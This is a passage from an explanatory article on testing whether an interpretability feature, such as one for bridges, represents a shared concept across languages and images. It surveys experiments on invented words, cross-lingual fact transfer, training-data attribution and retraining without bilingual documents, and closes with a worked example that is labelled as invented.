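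|---|---|---|---|
| New sentences without shared cues | fires in every language | fires only on familiar words for bridges | stops firing |
| Firings at all strengths | nearly all concern bridges | a few fixed words account for them | many contain the cue but no bridge |
| Rare and novel combinations | fires on descriptions, not on "pont" as a ship's deck | fires on the ship's deck, not on descriptions | follows the cue |
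| Patching | same bridge-related effect in every language | effects may differ, but can also match | affects predictions related to the cue |
| Invented word | fires on it in the untaught medium | silent | fires only if the lesson contained the cue |
| Corpus search | also fires on words that never appear near their translations | fires only on words that do | follows documents that contain the cue |
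| Retraining without bilingual documents about bridges | French response survives | French response disappears | survives if the cue remains |

A failure at the first step is usually enough to reject the claim as stated, provided the model understands the test sentences. The last two controls concern how the response arose, so they can't replace the others. If the French response disappears after retraining, only tests on the original feature can show whether the response was part of a real concept or an isolated link.

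### Teaching the model an invented word

An invented word can't have appeared in a phrasebook or caption in a model's training data. Studdiford and Misra (2026) used this in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* to test whether models can learn from pictures alone that a noun is plural. They added two new nouns to Qwen3-VL models with 2 and 4 billion parameters. Each noun was a single new token, so its spelling couldn't show whether it was plural. The training pictures showed either one imaginary creature or several, and the captions were identical apart from the new noun. Training changed only the embeddings of the two new tokens.

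The models then had to choose between singular and plural verbs in text without pictures. They chose correctly more often than chance, even with three other nouns between the subject and the verb, though less often than with real nouns.

Before teaching the new nouns, Studdiford and Misra had located internal activity that represents grammatical number for ordinary nouns such as "dogs". Changing this activity changed the verbs that the models preferred after the new nouns. The effect did not differ significantly between nouns taught with pictures and nouns taught with text. The models already had a link between pictures and number, probably learned from captions, and it extended to words that no caption had contained.

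A researcher could first find a bridge feature, then teach the model an invented word from photographs of bridges and check whether the feature fires on that word. But training might simply make the new word's embedding a near copy of the one for "bridge", and then even an either-or feature would fire. It would be safer to teach a meaning that has no single common word, such as a bridge for squirrels, and to check which existing embeddings the new one resembles.

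Models are much worse at carrying over arbitrary new facts from images to text. In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) invented 350 facts, such as the number on a fictional player's jersey. They trained three models to draw pictures showing these facts, using prompts that never stated them, and then asked the models about the facts in text.

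| Model | Correct in its pictures | Correct in text |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31.4% | 8.9% |
| GLM-Omni | 54.0% | 14.6% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61.1% | 20.0% |

SenseNova-U1 drew the right number for 88% of the entities in that category but never gave it in text, where guessing would be right about 16% of the time. Li and colleagues then taught the models the text answers for half of the entities, but the models still couldn't give the number for any entity in the other half.

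A plural noun fits a category the model already has, whereas a jersey number is a new association. So if the model fails to carry over an invented fact, that is weak evidence against a shared feature for something as familiar as a bridge.

Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, found better transfer with a simpler task. They trained Gemma 3 models to name 100 fictional people from either photographs or written descriptions, then tested them on the other medium. The models transferred some of what they had learned, and did so better from pictures to text than from text to pictures, but they were less accurate than in the medium they were trained on. Larger models were more accurate in both media but did not transfer a larger share of what they had learned.

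Adding captioned pictures of other fictional people improved the transfer, but adding captioned everyday photographs did not. The captions of other people can't have linked these faces to their descriptions. The model seems to have learned from them to match pictures with text for portraits, but not for all pictures. A bridge feature's response to photographs could likewise depend on captions about buildings and roads, even if no caption mentions a bridge.

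Similar experiments between languages give very different results depending on their design. Lasik, Dušek and Lango (2026), in *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs*, invented 400 people with Polish names and fine-tuned models on English questions about when they were born, when they died and where they lived. For half of the people, they also trained the models on the answers in a second language, then tested them on the other half in that language. Llama 8B answered 46.8% of the French questions and 14.9% of the Japanese ones correctly, while Qwen 8B answered only 7.8% correctly in Japanese.

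Random guesses would rarely be right, so some knowledge carried over. But each person had the same Polish name in both languages, which gave the model a shared cue. A harder test would be to have the model recall the fact from a French description of the person instead of the name.

Gaber and colleagues introduced facts during pretraining. For English and Russian, they found that exposure to a fact in the other language was worth only 1.9% as much as exposure in the language of the question. For English and Arabic, in a model with 7 billion parameters, it was worth 5.9%. Writing Arabic in Latin letters did not help a smaller model, which scored −0.3%. These percentages measure the relative value of two kinds of exposure, so they can't be compared directly with the accuracy figures for the fictional people.

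### Counting how often the model met a fact

Researchers can also study facts that nobody planted if they have an open training corpus and saved copies of the model from different stages of training. If a model can state a fact in Catalan that rarely appears in its Catalan training text, it may have learned the fact from another language.

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how OLMo 7B, a model with public training data, recalled 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the documents that contained both the subject and the answer, such as "France" and "Paris". After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled the fact.

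For each language, they then found the count that best separated facts the model recalled from facts it didn't. They attributed correct answers below this threshold mainly to transfer from English.

| Language | Threshold, in documents | Facts classified correctly | Facts recalled below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
| Chinese | 502 | 75% | 296 |
| Catalan | 2,506 | 63% | 384 |
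| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% | 209 |

The label "low-frequency" is misleading for some of these facts. An Arabic fact could appear in 3,000 documents and still fall below the threshold, so the model could have had plenty of opportunity to learn it directly. Many of the surprising successes also involved questions with few possible answers, such as which continent a country is in, so the model could often guess. The counts are less reliable for Catalan because names such as "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in several languages.

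Other evidence for transfer is more convincing. The model's internal representations of rare facts it got right became closer to their English versions than those of equally rare facts it got wrong. But the representations of the facts it got wrong also moved closer to English during training, so similar representations were not enough for recall.

Researchers could find out when a feature for bridges begins to respond to French by fitting a dictionary to several copies of the model saved at different points in training. They would also count how many French documents about bridges, and how many bilingual ones, the model had read by then. If the feature fired on French almost as soon as it fired on English, before the model had read much French about bridges, that would suggest transfer.

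Researchers can't separate the effect of bilingual documents from the effect of French text in general by studying a single concept, since frequent concepts tend to appear often in both. They would need to repeat the analysis for several hundred concepts and compare those with similar amounts of French text but different numbers of bilingual documents.

### Tracing the response to particular documents

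Counting documents treats each one as equally useful. *Training-data attribution* instead estimates how much each document contributed to something the model does. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, adapted it to single parts of a model, such as a neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature. In simplified notation, the influence of a training document $z$ is

$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla f$$

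For a bridge feature, $f$ could be its average strength on French sentences about bridges. The gradient $\nabla f$ is how $f$ changes as each relevant weight increases, and $\nabla L(z)$ is how the model's prediction error on the document changes. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the error as the weights change. A positive score means that counting the document more heavily in training would strengthen the feature's response to those French sentences.

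Suppose only two weights matter, $\nabla L(z)=(-2,1)$, $\nabla f=(3,0)$, and $H$ has no effect. Training lowers the error, so this document pushes the weights in the direction $(2,-1)$. The feature increases by 3 for each unit increase in the first weight, so the document's influence is $3\times2=6$.

The researchers tested the method on *induction heads*, the parts of a model that continue a repeated pattern. In models with 14 to 160 million parameters, removing highly influential samples, up to 10% of the training samples, delayed the appearance of these heads. Repeating the influential samples made the heads appear sooner, and removing or repeating random samples had little effect. But the heads eventually reached similar strength whether the influential samples were removed or repeated. If the same is true of a bridge feature, influential translations might make it respond to French earlier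 in training without being necessary for that response.

The study's evidence for sparse autoencoder features is preliminary and consists only of examples. The method was also applied to models with up to 7 billion parameters, but those models were not retrained to check the results.

To interpret the scores, researchers could calculate what share of the most influential documents is bilingual. *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks* (2023) uses a similar measure, the share of each language among the most influential training examples. The result depends on the baseline. If 30% of the most influential documents are bilingual, compared with 2% of the corpus, bilingual documents seem 15 times as common as expected. But if 10% of all documents about bridges are bilingual, they are actually only three times as common as expected.

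Searching the training data for a sentence takes less computation than working out which documents shaped a feature. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that matches text written by an OLMo model to identical wording in the model's training data. It would show whether a test sentence, or its published translation, was in the corpus. It can't show which documents shaped a feature, and it finds only exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that the tool had trouble finding the source of longer pieces of code after the variables were renamed. It could miss a paraphrased translation for the same reason.

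*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared OLMo 2 32B's answers to moral questions with the training text and found little verbatim overlap in any language, but a lack of matching text does not mean that the training data had no effect.

For a common word such as "bridge", a search of the training data will almost certainly find pages that also contain "pont", so finding one tells us little about whether the feature depends on such pages. Comparing many concepts is more useful. If features fire in both languages even for concepts whose English and French words never appear in the same document, the model can learn such features without direct pairing.

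### Retraining without the bilingual documents about one concept

Earlier experiments removed bilingual documents from the whole corpus. Removing only those about bridges would leave the model's French almost unchanged, so a weaker feature response to "pont" would be easier to interpret.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest existing experiment, in which the researchers removed facts from text in one language. They continued training an English-trained model on Persian after deleting material about 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died. The finished models, with 572 million parameters, chose the correct answer in Persian from five plausible options.

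| Persian training text | Text removed | Persian accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | none | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that contain both subject and answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Without random sentences that mention neither | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| No Persian training | not applicable | 26.0% |

The model kept much of its ability to answer questions about a fact when only the sentences stating that fact were removed from its training data. Removing random sentences had almost no effect, which shows that the loss of text alone did not cause the decline. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model still learned the facts from documents that mentioned the subject and the answer in different sentences. An experiment on bridges should therefore remove whole documents, because a page can connect "bridge" with "pont" even if the words are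 paragraphs apart.

Drawing the wrong answers at random from other facts of the same type also raised accuracy on questions that didn't mention the subject, from 32.4% to 42.4%. A model that associates a Persian name with Iran can rule out Berlin without knowing where the person was born.

Deleting documents can also change how the languages differ. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained tiny models on invented facts in two artificial languages. Facts carried over from one language to the other only if the models developed similar representations for both early in training. Such representations developed less often when some answers were more common in one language than in the other, because the language itself then helped to predict the answer. Adding new facts to balance how often each answer appeared in the two languages improved transfer, even when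 no fact appeared in both.

If deleting bilingual pages also removed much of the French text about bridges, the feature might stop responding to French for that reason alone. The researcher should therefore replace the deleted pages with separate English and French pages about bridges, in the same proportions.

The full experiment would have these steps:

- Find bilingual documents with the two-stage filter that Shao and colleagues used, and select those that mention a bridge in either language.
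- Replace them with monolingual documents about bridges.
- Train a second model after replacing the same number of bilingual documents about something unrelated, such as cooking.
- Fit a dictionary to each model, using only monolingual text, and test the bridge features on the same new sentences.

If the feature still responded to French, that would show the model didn't need documents that pair the two languages on this subject, though other bilingual text might still have helped. Words that Rooryck and colleagues never switched still moved closer to their translations, so pages pairing "river" with "rivière" might also bring "bridge" closer to "pont".

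Each model that Shao and colleagues trained took about 6,144 hours on an A100, a processor used for training AI. Training both versions three times, to allow for chance differences, would take almost 37,000 hours. Researchers would need far less computing time per concept if they chose 400 concepts, replaced the bilingual documents for a random half of them in a single run, and compared the two halves, as long as the concepts were not closely related. A trial with models as small as those of Rooryck and colleagues, who trained eight copies for each condition, would also take much less computing time.

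### What outsiders can run

Outsiders can't run any of these controls on the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, because all of them require access to the feature's activations, which Anthropic has not given the public. Outsiders can prompt a closed model and study its answers, but they can't tell from the answers which features fired. They could write secret test sentences for the company to run, though they would have to trust the company's results.

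For models with public weights but unpublished training data, such as Llama and Gemma, outsiders can run every control up to teaching the model an invented word. They can't search the training documents or retrain the model with some of those documents removed. They could do both with OLMo, whose training data is public, but the results might not apply to a model trained on different data.

### A worked verdict

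Suppose a feature has the label "bridges, in any language or medium". The example and its figures are invented. A researcher writes 200 new sentences about bridges in each of three languages, without names or numbers, and 200 about tunnels and ferries. Each sentence about bridges uses the ordinary word for a bridge, and the researcher records whether the feature fires on that word. In the other sentences, the researcher checks the word for the tunnel or ferry. The researcher also takes 200 photographs of bridges over water and 200 of water without a bridge, and records whether the feature fires on any part of each picture.

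| Input | Fires when there is a bridge | Fires when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| English | 92% | 3% |
| French | 84% | 4% |
| Korean | 41% | 3% |
| Photographs | 70% | 38% |

With 200 items per group, chance should usually shift these rates by no more than about 7 percentage points. The feature reliably distinguishes bridges from tunnels and ferries in English and French. Names and numbers can't explain this, but the feature could still be responding only to the words "bridge" and "pont". It appears to miss most bridges in Korean text, and in photographs, the water alone often activates it. So far, the evidence supports little more than the description "responds to English and French words for bridges".

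The researcher next describes bridges without using any word for them, as in "stone arches carry the road across the river", and writes similar descriptions of tunnels and ferries. The feature fires at least once in 74% of the English descriptions of bridges, 70% of the French and 68% of the Korean. In each language, it fires in no more than 7% of the tunnel and ferry descriptions.

A list of words can't explain this result, so it favours a shared concept in all three languages. It also suggests a reason for the low Korean rate. The usual Korean word for a bridge, 다리, also means "leg", and the verb that makes the meaning clear often comes at the end of the sentence. When the model processes 다리, it may not yet have the context to distinguish the two meanings. If the French descriptions had scored 9%, an isolated link to "pont" would have been the better explanation.

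For the photographs, the researcher adds 200 pictures of bridges over roads and railways, with no water visible. The feature fires on only 9% of them, compared with 2% of pictures with neither water nor a bridge. So a bridge makes the feature more likely to fire on a picture of a river, but has little effect on other pictures. Water, a common cue, explains much of the response that had looked multimodal.

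After these two results, "bridges, in English, French and Korean text" is a reasonable label for what the feature detects, and the researcher should drop "in any medium". They would still need patching to find out whether the model uses the feature the same way in all three languages.
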